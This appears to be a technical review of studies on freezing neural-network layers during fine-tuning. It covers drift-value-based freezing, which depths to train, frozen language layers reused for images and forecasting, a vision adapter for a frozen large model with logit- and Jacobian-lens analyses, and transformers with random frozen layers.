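A layer with frozen weights can still produce different outputs after fine-tuning, because training elsewhere in the network can change its inputs. For example, a frozen neuron that doubles its input will output 3 instead of 2 if training raises that input from 1 to 1.5. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, argues that the best choice of weights to freeze depends on whether training the other weights can change the inputs to the frozen ones.

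The clearest test used VGG-8, an image classifier that isn't a Transformer. Aguilar froze 70 per cent of its units, cut the connections from trainable units into frozen ones, and trained it to recognise digits. The network kept 57.3 per cent accuracy on its original classes, compared with 32.6 per cent after training every weight at a low learning rate. When the connections stayed in place, the same selection of frozen units preserved less of that accuracy than a random selection.

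In a Transformer, frozen neurons read a residual stream to which trainable components keep writing, so Aguilar estimates how much damage a change to each weight would do. If a weight multiplies an input x, changing the weight by δ changes the output by δx, whatever the weight's current value. The score, called drift-value, is

drift-value = r² × average of x²,

where r measures how strongly that output affects the computation that follows. If r is equal for two weights, one whose input is usually 3 scores nine times as high as one whose input is usually 1. The method, Guarded Freezing, holds fixed all attention weights and the MLP weights with the highest scores.

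Aguilar tested this by teaching 150 invented facts to Qwen3 1.7B. In the table, "Old tasks" is the lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing gives about 25 per cent. "New facts" is the share of questions on which the model ranked the right answer above nine alternatives.

| Frozen weights | Old tasks | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 57.7% | – |
| None | 26.3% | 98.8% |
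| Attention | 35.6% | 99.0% |
| Attention and a random 35% of MLP weights | 42.6% | 99.4% |
| Attention and the 35% of MLP weights with the highest drift-value | 50.2% | 99.0% |

The model learned nearly all the facts in every condition, so its success with some weights frozen is no evidence of where it would otherwise have stored them. The choice of frozen weights did affect what the model forgot. But a high drift-value shows only that changing a weight would probably disturb the output, not that the weight stores an old skill. Empirical Fisher, an established score based on gradients, preserved 51.1 per cent, too close to drift-value's result to distinguish the two. Aguilar also chose a learning rate high enough to cause severe forgetting, and selecting weights generally helped less when there was less forgetting to prevent.

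Researchers can even store a new skill outside the original network. Aguilar trained DINOv3, a vision Transformer, to recognise objects from sets of points in three dimensions. When Aguilar froze the original network and added new MLP units, accuracy on photographs fell only from 72.8 to 72.5 per cent, and accuracy on the new task reached 86.8 per cent. When Aguilar instead trained the original weights, using drift-value to choose which of them to freeze, accuracy on the new task reached 88.2 per cent, but accuracy on photographs fell to 44.0 per cent.

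### Training the first half or the middle

Two other studies from 2026 ask which depths to train. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, recommend training the first half of the layers and freezing the second. They continued pretraining Qwen3 0.6B on 262 billion tokens of Chinese text, then tested it on C-Eval and CMMLU, two sets of Chinese exam questions. These are the accuracies when they compared the probabilities of the available answers:

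| Trained layers | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.32% | 25.27% |
| First half | 29.55% | 28.42% |
| Second half | 25.55% | 25.61% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent, and the best model scored only slightly above that. Wu and colleagues give no score for the model before this training, so it is unclear whether training the first half taught it something or merely damaged it less. One of the answers they present as a good example from the best model wrongly calls New York the capital of the United States.

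The training loss ended lower when only the first half of the layers was trainable than when all of them were. A fully trainable model could have reached the same loss by leaving its second half unchanged, so its higher loss suggests that the training settings, which were the same in all three runs, suited it badly. The difference isn't evidence that the later layers store knowledge that training shouldn't change.

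Wu and colleagues based their recommendation on two measurements. Using the logit lens, they found that the probability of the model's final answer changed most, in relative terms, in late layers. When they set the activations of the examples in a prompt to zero, the effect on the output changed most abruptly between early layers. They infer that late layers carry out the task and early layers are better suited to adaptation. However, the logit lens often can't decode early layers, and a layer's sensitivity to zeroed activations may differ from its sensitivity to small changes in its weights.

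Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) instead favour the middle layers in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the desired answers. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to selected weight matrices. They divided each model's layers into five equal groups.

With trained additions in only the second fifth of its layers, OLMo2 7B scored 37.5 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 28 per cent when every layer had them. (The paper labels the groups of layers inconsistently, but its description of the last group suggests that they run from input to output.) The best choice for the 13-billion-parameter model was the middle three fifths, which gave 30 per cent, compared with 27 for all layers. For the 32-billion-parameter model it was the second and third fifths, which gave 32 per cent, compared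 with 29 for all layers. Training only the first fifth lowered accuracy to 22 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter model and 25 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter model. In the smallest model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5 per cent, compared with 19 for all layers.

Training only the last layers worked badly, even though they change most in ordinary fine-tuning. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the change in attention weights grew from about 0.05 in early layers to more than 0.10 in the last. A large change during ordinary fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to which layers are worth training alone.

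The exact gains are less certain. The best group of layers varied between models, and picking the best of several combinations by GSM8K score exaggerates its advantage. The largest model also did no better than the one with 7 billion parameters, so something other than the choice of layers probably limited the scores.

### Why the recommendations differ

The three studies trained their models on different material and measured success differently:

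| | Continued pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Guarded Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 262 billion tokens of Chinese text | Prompts with desired answers | 150 invented facts |
| What training changed | All layers or one half | LoRA additions in chosen layers | Individual weights at every depth |
| Main test | Chinese exam questions | School mathematics | Recall of the new facts |
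| Test of forgetting | None separate from the main test | Perplexity on instruction-following text | Worst score on three older benchmarks |
| Recommendation | Train the first half | Train the middle | Freeze attention and the MLP weights with high drift-value |

The first two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Wu and colleagues never trained the middle layers alone, and the best fifth of the layers in OLMo2 7B lies within the first half, which they recommend training. Both studies found that training only the layers nearest the output worked badly. Late layers have little direct effect on later tokens, which may matter for a long calculation. Guarded Freezing doesn't compare depths, so its results can't favour either recommendation.

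The amount of forgetting also differed greatly between the studies. Zhao and colleagues measured it by perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. LoRA in every layer of the 13-billion-parameter model raised perplexity on one set of text from 14.53 to 14.70, while training two middle groups raised it to 14.54. The larger increase corresponds to a rise of only about 0.012 in the loss. In Aguilar's experiment, unrestricted training reduced the model's score on its worst benchmark almost to chance. A method that prevents the small rise in perplexity may not prevent that much larger drop. Aguilar also mentions AWARe, which trains attention and freezes the MLPs, the opposite of Guarded Freezing.

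These recommendations can differ from the ablation results because layers whose removal destroys a model's mathematical ability may already work well enough to be left unchanged during further training.

### When freezing blocks learning

Freezing did prevent learning in one example from robot control. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers usually build them from a model pretrained on images and text. In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze parts of such models while training the rest on robot demonstrations. The table shows success rates on two sets of simulated tasks similar to those in training.

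| Frozen part | SimplerEnv | LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 83% |
| Both image encoders | 20.0% | 92% |
| All language layers | 0.0% | 29% |
| Early language layers only | 0.0% | 91% |

Freezing the language layers completely blocked adaptation on SimplerEnv and severely limited it on LIBERO-90. This was probably because their existing outputs weren't suitable for choosing movements and training the other parts couldn't make up for this. The result can't mean that these layers already stored the skill, because they had never controlled a robot. Freezing the image encoders, by contrast, improved the robot's performance, even though it needs them to see.

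Freezing only the early language layers stopped all learning on one set of tasks but improved results on the other, so testing just one set would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. The two sets also used different models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models or the tasks caused the difference.

### Differences between training runs

The effect of freezing can change with the random seed, which determines the initial weights among other things, even when the model design and task stay the same. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained a two-layer Transformer from scratch on copying, sorting, arithmetic and other simple tasks, and froze one layer for the first 1,000 steps. Without freezing, the model took 19,500 steps to reach lasting accuracy of at least 50 per cent on three-digit addition. It took 33,500 steps with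 the second layer frozen and 11,500 with the first frozen.

These figures suggest that early training of the second layer helps the model learn addition and that early training of the first layer hinders it. But with another seed, freezing either layer made the model learn addition later. The paper also lists 7,500 steps for the same task and model size without freezing, so ordinary variation between runs may be as large as the effect. Billa concludes that the experiment doesn't provide reliable causal evidence.

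Fine-tuning results probably vary less between runs than results of training from scratch, because every run can start from the same pretrained weights, though the data order and other random choices still differ. Wu and colleagues report a standard deviation of zero, but they tested the same trained models five times, so this figure doesn't measure variation between training runs. Aguilar repeated the main language-model comparison with nine seeds. In all nine, freezing the MLP weights with the highest drift-value preserved more than freezing random ones, by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

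## Do frozen language layers help with images and other data?

Frozen layers that help a model learn a new text task may simply be supplying knowledge of language. Researchers therefore use images, protein sequences and electricity readings to test whether layers trained only on text also help with other kinds of data. Some keep the language weights frozen, while others train them further. If frozen weights help, the network can use their computation unchanged, whereas weights that help only after further training may just be easy to adapt.

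### GPT-2 with a new input and output

In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention and MLP weights in every layer of GPT-2 and called the result a Frozen Pretrained Transformer. They trained only new linear input and output layers, the scales and shifts in LayerNorm, and the position embeddings (vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence). For a set of small photographs, they trained about 0.086 per cent of the network's 124 million weights.

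The input and output layers processed one token at a time, so information could pass between tokens only through the frozen attention heads. Training could still change which tokens the heads attended to, because it changed their inputs.

The seven tasks had little to do with ordinary text. One was to recall one of five 1,000-bit strings from a copy with about half its bits hidden. Another was to compute the XOR of two bit strings, which is 1 wherever their bits differ. In ListOps, the model had to compute nested operations, such as "maximum" and "minimum", on lists of digits. It also had to identify handwritten digits from MNIST and sort small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, with both kinds of image cut into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. A harder version of CIFAR-10 used greyscale images and made every pixel a separate token. The last task was to predict which of 1,195 folds a protein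 has from its amino acid sequence.

The table shows accuracy for 12-layer networks with frozen layers. For the last column, Lu and colleagues drew random weights with the same mean and standard deviation as GPT-2's trained weights in each layer.

| Task | GPT-2's weights | Random weights | Random weights with GPT-2's statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit recall | 100% | 75.8% | 100% |
| XOR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
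| ListOps | 38.4% | 34.3% | 37.4% |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 91.7% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 61.7% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel per token | 38.6% | 36.1% | 33.1% |
| Protein folds | 12.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |

GPT-2's weights did better than ordinary random weights on every task except XOR, which both solved. Lu and colleagues conclude that better-chosen random weights can't replace language pretraining. The two CIFAR-10 tasks support this, since giving the random weights the same statistics as GPT-2's made the results worse. But the same change closed almost 90% of the gap on MNIST and all of it on bit recall, so much of the advantage on those two tasks seems to come from the size of the weights rather than how pretraining arranged them.

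In another test, Lu and colleagues used only the first few layers for ListOps and trained just the output layer and LayerNorm. With two layers, GPT-2's weights reached 36 per cent accuracy and random weights reached 16 per cent. With six layers, the figures were 38 and 35 per cent. Pretrained attention may therefore need fewer layers than random attention to combine tokens.

Lu and colleagues claimed that frozen GPT-2 performed about as well as Transformers with every weight trained on the task. On CIFAR-10, however, the frozen network had the advantage of depth. It had 36 layers and scored 72.1 per cent, while the fully trained network had 3 layers and scored 70.3 per cent. They used only 3 layers because they found deeper networks hard to train on such small datasets. When they unfroze all of the 12-layer GPT-2, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.2 to 32.9 per cent, which suggests a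 problem with the training settings, as in the experiment on Chinese text.

### The learning rate behind the result

The problem was the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Lu and colleagues had used 0.001 for every task except protein folds. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021), Rothermel, Li and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They used separate validation data to choose the best rate for each kind of network, and averaged the test results over three runs.

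| Weights | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, pretrained | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| All trained, random start | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| All trained, pretrained start | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

On every task, training all the weights gave better results than freezing them. On the one-pixel task, a learning rate of 0.001 is just below the point at which fully trainable networks start to fail, and any lower rate would have reversed the original conclusion. Rothermel and colleagues also found errors in how the original code prepared ListOps. The code cut every problem to 512 tokens, although some had 2,000, and left out the closing brackets, so no network could have solved the long problems. The new ListOps scores therefore can't be compared with the old ones.

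Frozen pretrained weights still beat frozen random ones on all four tasks, so part of the original result held. But the size of the advantage changed with tuning. It shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5 on MNIST and grew from 2.5 points to 10.5 on the one-pixel task. The new experiment didn't test random weights with GPT-2's statistics, so it is unclear how much of the 10.5-point advantage depends on the arrangement of the weights.

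GPT-2's weights clearly helped as a starting point for training on the one-pixel task and helped slightly on MNIST, but they did not help on the other two tasks. Language pretraining can therefore be useful outside language even when freezing the pretrained weights is a bad way to use it.

### Language weights as a starting point for vision

Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, tested this second use on newer and larger models. They gave GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B a new input layer for image patches and trained all the weights on image classification. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. These are the test accuracies:

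| Model | Starting weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Random | 86.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-2 | Pretrained on text | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Random | 79.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Pretrained on text | 89.4% | 64.7% |

The gain is much larger for Llama, but partly because Llama did so badly from a random start. With random starting weights, it classified 99.3 per cent of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly but scored lower on the test than the smaller GPT-2. It had overfitted, meaning it had learned details of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. Pretraining may have helped the larger model mostly by reducing this overfitting.

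Luo and Shen also trained only the first few layers and left the later ones frozen. With correct labels on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 73.9 per cent when they trained the first layer, 82.6 with the first two, 85.5 with the first five and 87.1 with all of them. Keeping the later layers as GPT-2 had learned them from text therefore lowered accuracy by less than two points when the first five were trained. Without the same test on frozen random layers, we can't tell whether the later layers helped with the images or merely passed on what the first five had computed.

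The claim that training a few layers can beat training all of them comes from a different measurement, how well the models fit random labels. Luo and Shen trained the models on randomly labelled images to adapt the language weights to images before the real task. GPT-2 fitted 96.5 per cent of the labels with the first five layers trainable and 93.9 per cent with all layers trainable. Starting from random weights, it fitted only 34.2 per cent. Fitting random labels is memorisation, so these figures show that pretrained weights are easier to train, not that they hold anything specific to vision.

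The resulting features are still far from those of a specialised vision model. When the model was prepared this way on a set of ImageNet photographs, a linear classifier on its features reached 33.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, slightly more than the 32.2 per cent from a method based on recognising image rotations. DINO, a vision model with a different design and training procedure, reached 62.2 per cent.

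### One frozen layer inside a vision model

In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023) placed only the last layer of LLaMA-7B between a vision Transformer and its classifier, with a trainable linear layer on each side to match the widths. They kept the LLaMA layer frozen and trained everything else from scratch. They also removed the LLaMA layer's position encoding and let every image patch attend to every other, since patches don't arrive in order as words do.

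Accuracy on ImageNet rose for all three sizes of vision Transformer, from 72.1 to 73.2 per cent in the smallest, 80.1 to 80.7 in the middle one and 80.6 to 81.7 in the largest. There were similar gains in recognising actions in video, though results on three-dimensional point clouds were mixed. Pang and colleagues tested several explanations on the middle-sized model:

| Addition to the vision Transformer | ImageNet accuracy |
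|---|---|
| None | 80.1% |
| Two linear layers with an activation function and LayerNorm between them | 80.4% |
| Two linear layers with the frozen LLaMA layer between them | 80.7% |
| Two linear layers with a trainable LLaMA layer between them | 78.9% |

About half of the gain remained without the LLaMA layer. The other half could come from pretraining on text or from adding any large layer with attention, and this comparison doesn't separate the two. A frozen layer of the same design with random weights would be a closer control. Layers from different depths of LLaMA gave different accuracies despite being the same size, which is some evidence that the particular weights matter. But a difference of 0.3 points is small enough to need confirmation from repeated training runs.

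The trainable LLaMA layer's low score, which seems to favour freezing, also depends on how researchers train the model. The trainable version fitted the training images better but the validation images worse. But in a shorter run of 100 epochs (passes through the training data), training the LLaMA layer improved accuracy.

Pang and colleagues propose that the frozen layer acts as a filter that picks out the patches most relevant to the prediction and strengthens their contribution. They compared the most active patches with outlines of the objects and found a closer match in models with the LLaMA layer, but the layer's attention scores were mostly noisy. The match was also already better in the linear layer before the LLaMA layer. The frozen layer may therefore help partly by changing what the trainable layers below it learn, so the filtering need not happen inside it.

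In a later experiment, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a frozen language block can also lower accuracy. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, they placed a block from a pretrained language model between an image network and its classifier, and trained the rest using ordinary image class labels and no text.

| Test set | Without the block | With the frozen block |
|---|---|---|
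| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.0% | 74.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 58.7% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 65.2% |
| Skewed-CelebA | 61.3% | 75.9% |

The largest gain came on Skewed-CelebA, a dataset with a misleading pattern. Most of its training photographs show blonde women or men with other hair colours, and the test includes the opposite combinations. Accuracy for women who weren't blonde rose from 27.7 to 53.8 per cent. Waterbirds has a similar pattern, with training images that show water birds against water and land birds against land.

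Any fixed transformation before the classifier might make a misleading cue harder to exploit, so these gains over a network without the block don't show that the block supplied knowledge of language. The filter explanation fits badly here because attention can't select among patches if it receives only one vector, and Gowda and colleagues describe the image network's output as one vector per image.

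### Removing the language model from a forecaster

Several forecasting systems pass time series (sequences of measurements, such as hourly electricity use) through a pretrained language model, in the hope that its skill with sequences of words carries over. Researchers have gone further with these systems and removed the language model.

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested three of these systems. They treat the language weights differently:

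- OneFitsAll freezes GPT-2's attention and MLP weights and trains its LayerNorm and position embeddings, as in the Frozen Pretrained Transformer.
- Time-LLM keeps the whole of LLaMA frozen.
- CALF produces its forecasts with a GPT-2 that it adapts through LoRA, and uses a second, frozen copy during training.

Tan and colleagues built three simpler versions of each system: one without the language model, one with a single new attention layer in its place, and one with a single new Transformer layer in its place. They trained each version and compared its forecasts with the original system's on 13 datasets, by average absolute error and average squared error, for a total of 26 comparisons per system. At least one simpler version beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

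Each version with a language model was compared with three simpler versions at once. If all four were equally good, the one with the language model would come first about a quarter of the time, and a simpler version would win 19 or 20 of the 26 comparisons. The result for OneFitsAll is therefore what we'd expect if GPT-2 made no difference. The result for Time-LLM looks worse than that, although the two kinds of error on one dataset are not independent tests.

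The reproduction of Time-LLM also did worse on several datasets than its developers had reported. On road traffic, its squared error was 0.421, compared with 0.387 in the original paper. The best simpler version reached 0.416, which beats the reproduction but not the original result. The difference between the two Time-LLM results may come from tuning or something else, but it makes the simpler versions' perfect score against Time-LLM less reliable.

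The more relevant control for frozen-layer research is to keep the architecture and randomise the weights. Tan and colleagues report that randomising the weights had no impact on forecasting performance, and that the language models didn't help even with only 10 per cent of the training data. They also found that a simple model that cuts the series into short segments and applies attention to them performed about as well as the systems with language models. The parts around the language model therefore seem able to do the forecasting without it.

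Tan and colleagues trained every simplified version, so their experiment shows that these tasks don't require a language model. A forecaster trained with a language model might still use it. But for someone choosing a forecasting method, it matters more that the language model isn't required, because the simpler versions train and run up to a thousand times faster.

### An adapter between an image encoder and a language model

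Language layers have a more obvious use when the task involves both images and words. Researchers can leave a language model frozen and train a small module, called an adapter or projector, to convert image features into vectors that the model accepts in place of word embeddings. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues described an early system with a frozen language model in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021). Merullo and colleagues used linear layers to connect image features to a language model in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2023).

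*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. An image encoder with about 400 million parameters, taken from the vision-language model Kimi K2.6, turns each image into patch vectors. An MLP with about 50 million parameters converts each vector separately. GLM-5.2 then processes the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence.

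Training changes only the adapter. The error is measured on GLM-5.2's answer, and the gradient passes back through the frozen layers to the adapter, which learns to produce vectors that lead those layers to the right answer. Lee and colleagues started with an adapter made for Kimi and used a linear map to convert its output to GLM-5.2's embedding space. They trained it on 131,072 conversations about images, then used reinforcement learning on math problems shown only as pictures of text, so GLM-5.2 had to get the whole problem through the adapter to answer correctly.

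They then asked the same multiple-choice questions with and without the images. MMMU and the harder MMMU-Pro cover many academic subjects, and BLINK tests visual skills such as judging which of two points is nearer.

| Test | Guessing | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4% | 63.6% | 71.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% |
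| BLINK, several images | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |

With the adapter, GLM-5.2 answers 56.8 per cent of MMMU-Pro questions correctly, but it answers 42.3 per cent correctly in the text-only control, so the images add only 14.5 points. Images help most when they contain data that the question doesn't repeat. Adding them raised accuracy on MMMU's accounting questions from 36.7 to 56.7 per cent but lowered it on art questions from 63.3 to 56.7 per cent.

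Some of the weak results come from the adapter's training rather than a limit of the frozen layers. Each original training example had only one image. With several images, 44.5 per cent of GLM-5.2's responses contained no answer that the scoring program could read. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues joined each question's images into one picture and trained the adapter further on 1,000 examples of matching points between two views. Accuracy at matching points rose from 26.2 to 56.4 per cent, with GLM-5.2 still frozen.

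Among Qwen3 models with adapters of about the same size, scores on MMMU-Pro rose with the size of the frozen model up to 14 billion parameters. The models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 31.9, 41.3, 45.3 and 43.4 per cent. Their scores without images stayed fairly flat, so up to 14 billion parameters, larger models seem to make better use of what the adapter provides. Nemotron-3-Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, scored 56.9 per cent, almost the same as GLM-5.2. Lee and colleagues trained the two largest systems differently from the Qwen3 ones, and the main results come from single training runs in a company preprint, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

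### Two lenses on a dog

When GLM-5.2 is given an image of a dog, the adapter might deliver surface features such as colour and texture, which the frozen layers combine into the concept of a dog. Or the encoder and adapter might already produce something close to that concept, so that the frozen layers only have to connect it with the word "dog".

Lee and colleagues first used the logit lens on photographs of dogs on grass, comparing the scores for "dog" and "grass" for each patch at each layer. In the early layers, "grass" scored higher on every patch. "Dog" began to score higher on the dog's patches only in the middle layers, as Neo and colleagues had found in another vision-language model, LLaVA. The frozen layers therefore seem to form the concept of a dog.

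The Jacobian lens gave a different result. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to identify what a language model is ready to put into words. Let h(l) be the residual stream at layer l, and u(w) the vector for word w in the unembedding matrix. Leaving out the final normalisation, the two lenses give the word these scores:

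Logit lens: u(w) · h(l)

Jacobian lens: v(w, l) · h(l), where v(w, l) = E[∂(u(w) · h(final)) / ∂h(l)]

The derivative measures how much the word's final logit responds to a small change in each entry of the stream at layer l. It includes the effects of all the remaining layers, both attention and MLPs. E averages the derivative over inputs, here 23 images, which gives one fixed direction for each word and layer.

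The small network from the start of this reference shows the difference between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. After layer 1 its stream is (1, 2). Layer 2 adds half of the second coordinate to the first, and the resulting first coordinate is the output. The logit lens uses only the first coordinate of the stream after layer 1, so it gives 1. The derivative of the output with respect to that stream is (1, 0.5), so the Jacobian lens gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the actual output. The match is exact because layer 2 is linear, but in a real model the Jacobian lens is only an approximation.

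The Jacobian lens favoured "dog" on the dog's patches from layer 12 of GLM-5.2's 78 layers, while still favouring "grass" on most grass patches. To check that the lens wasn't simply biased towards one word, Lee and colleagues compared "dog" with "cat" on six photographs of each animal. The Jacobian lens distinguished the animals from the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50 and often favoured "dog" on cat patches.

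Lee and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the adapter's output to separate patches showing an object from patches showing background. The probe reached an AUC of 0.96, meaning a randomly chosen object patch scored higher than a randomly chosen background patch 96 per cent of the time. Probes on GLM-5.2's own layers raised the AUC by at most 0.03. They conclude that the adapter's output already contains the concepts and that the frozen layers translate them into the model's vocabulary.

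### Why the lenses disagree

The logit lens can't decode image patches as they enter GLM-5.2. Lee and colleagues compared each converted patch with every word embedding in the model, and the closest match had an average cosine of 0.059, hardly more than the 0.057 for random vectors. The average image vector and the average text vector were nearly perpendicular at the input, with a cosine of 0.02, which rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by the last layer. The early layers could therefore carry a "dog" signal in a direction that the logit lens doesn't detect.

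The Jacobian lens can show a concept too early, because it includes computation that the model hasn't yet performed. Suppose an early layer represents only fur in an image patch, and a later layer turns fur into support for the word "dog". The derivative will connect the fur direction with the logit of "dog", so the lens will output "dog" at the early layer. This shows that the remaining layers can produce the word from information in the stream, but not whether they translate a finished concept or help to build it.

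The probe could score well even if the patch representations don't distinguish a dog from a cat, because separating an object from its background may need only colour, texture or sharp edges. The first probe already scored 0.96, so the later layers could have added at most 0.04, and an improvement of up to 0.03 isn't evidence that they do little. A probe for the kind of animal would have addressed the question more directly.

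Lee and colleagues also tested the Jacobian directions by adding the "cat" direction to the patches that covered the dog in photographs of dogs, scaled to a fifth of the stream's average length there. They tested 12 images at two layers each. In 22 to 24 of the 24 cases, the logit of "cat" overtook that of "dog" and GLM-5.2 answered "cat". Random directions changed at most one case, and adding the "cat" direction to the words of the question changed none. GLM-5.2 still gave the right colour for the animal in 11 of 12 cases, so the intervention hadn't simply destroyed the image.

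This is good evidence that GLM-5.2's later layers respond to the direction. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the direction when processing real images of cats, because the Jacobian lens selects the direction that raises the word's logit fastest on average. Adding the difference between the average activations for cats and dogs, the most natural alternative, also changed at most one case at the same strength. That difference may contain a lot that is irrelevant to the answer, so adding it at a higher strength might have worked. But the Jacobian direction could also be changing the answer through a pathway that the model hardly uses for ordinary cat pictures, like the dormant pathways that can mislead activation patching.

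The findings don't extend to the smaller models either. In the 4, 8 and 14 billion parameter Qwen3 models, the Jacobian lens only weakly distinguished dogs from cats, and adding its directions changed at most one answer in 12. Without intervention, all three models correctly named the animals in the photographs, so either they obtain the concept in a different way or the lens fails to detect it. Lee and colleagues don't attribute the difference to size, because the models also differ in family and reinforcement learning.

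### What would decide between the two explanations

A first step would be to train probes for the kind of animal on the encoder's output, the adapter's output and every layer of GLM-5.2. The photographs would need similar backgrounds so that a probe couldn't identify the animal from its surroundings. If accuracy were already close to its maximum at the adapter's output, the frozen layers would contribute little to identifying the animal. Comparing accuracy at the encoder's and adapter's outputs would also show which of the two makes the animal identifiable. The adapter processes each patch separately, so any information in a patch's vector about neighbouring patches must come from the encoder.

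The next step would be to use LEACE to erase the linear difference between cats and dogs from the adapter's output, then test whether GLM-5.2 can still name the animal and train new probes to detect the difference in later layers. If the difference stayed absent and the model could no longer name the animal, GLM-5.2 would seem to depend on the adapter to supply the distinction in linear form. If the distinction reappeared, as parts of speech did in BERT, the frozen layers could reconstruct it from other features. They might not do so on ordinary images, where the distinction is already available.

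Blocking attention between image patches inside GLM-5.2 would be another way to test the explanations. To combine separate patches of ear, fur and tail into a dog, a model needs to move information between them. If GLM-5.2 could still name the animal when only the words of the question could attend to the patches, the encoder must have done most of the combining.

Whether frozen language layers help may also depend on the concept. The encoder can mark an image patch as part of a dog before GLM-5.2 receives it. But the encoder never receives the question, so if someone asks whether the dog is to the left of the ball, GLM-5.2's frozen layers have to select the two objects and relate them to the words.

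## How much can a Transformer do with layers frozen at random values?

A Transformer can learn some tasks perfectly even if its layers keep the random weights they had before training. Good results with frozen pretrained layers are therefore weak evidence about pretraining until researchers repeat the experiment with random layers. Any ability that the random network also shows must come from the architecture, the input or the trained parts. The frozen GPT-2 experiments included this control. For the same reason, researchers who erase directions from a layer compare the result with that of erasing random directions.

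### Training only the embeddings and the output

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, kept all the attention and MLP weights of two-layer Transformers at their random starting values. They trained only the token embeddings, the position embeddings and the unembedding matrix. The four tasks were to add two numbers modulo 199 (keeping the remainder after division by 199), to find the value paired with a given marker in a list of up to 30 pairs, to add two ten-digit numbers, and to decide whether a string of brackets is balanced. These are the median accuracies over ten runs:

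| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | All weights trained, width 1,024 | All weights trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Brackets | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

The trained weights can't store the answers to ten-digit addition. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and Zhong and Andreas trained only about 104,000 weights for this task, so the random layers must do part of the calculation. The bracket task is a weaker test, because a simplified network that replaced attention with a plain sum over earlier tokens scored 97.3 per cent on it, but only 26.4 per cent on addition.

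A random layer can help because training can adapt the inputs to it. Suppose a frozen neuron outputs max(0, 0.7p − 1.3q), where 0.7 and 1.3 are random, and the task requires max(0, a − b). Training can encode a as p = a/0.7 and b as q = b/1.3, so the neuron gives the right answer. But if p encodes one bit and q encodes another, no encoding would make this neuron output 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. A wide network has thousands of random neurons, which gives training many more operations to use.

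Training can adapt the inputs to random attention heads in the same way. In the retrieval task, Zhong and Andreas found a pattern like that of induction heads. Values attended to their markers in the first layer, and the final marker attended to the matching value in the second. Finding this pattern in a pretrained model therefore does not prove that training shaped those heads' query and key weights.

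Training the unembedding alone gave only 17.7 per cent on retrieval, not far above the roughly 13 per cent expected from picking a listed value at random. Training the embeddings alone was enough for every task except modular addition. Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic capabilities are present before training, but the trained embeddings may contain part of the algorithm. For modular addition, training arranged the embeddings of the numbers in a circle, which turns adding numbers into adding angles.

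### Useful subspaces and their limits

Zhong and Andreas attribute these results to subspace selection, in which training steers the activations into a few directions where the random layers already perform the required computation. After the first layer of the modular addition network, the ten directions of greatest variation accounted for 63.6 per cent of the variance in the 1,024-dimensional stream. The ten most variable individual entries accounted for only 3.3 per cent, so the computation used a few directions that were spread across many entries.

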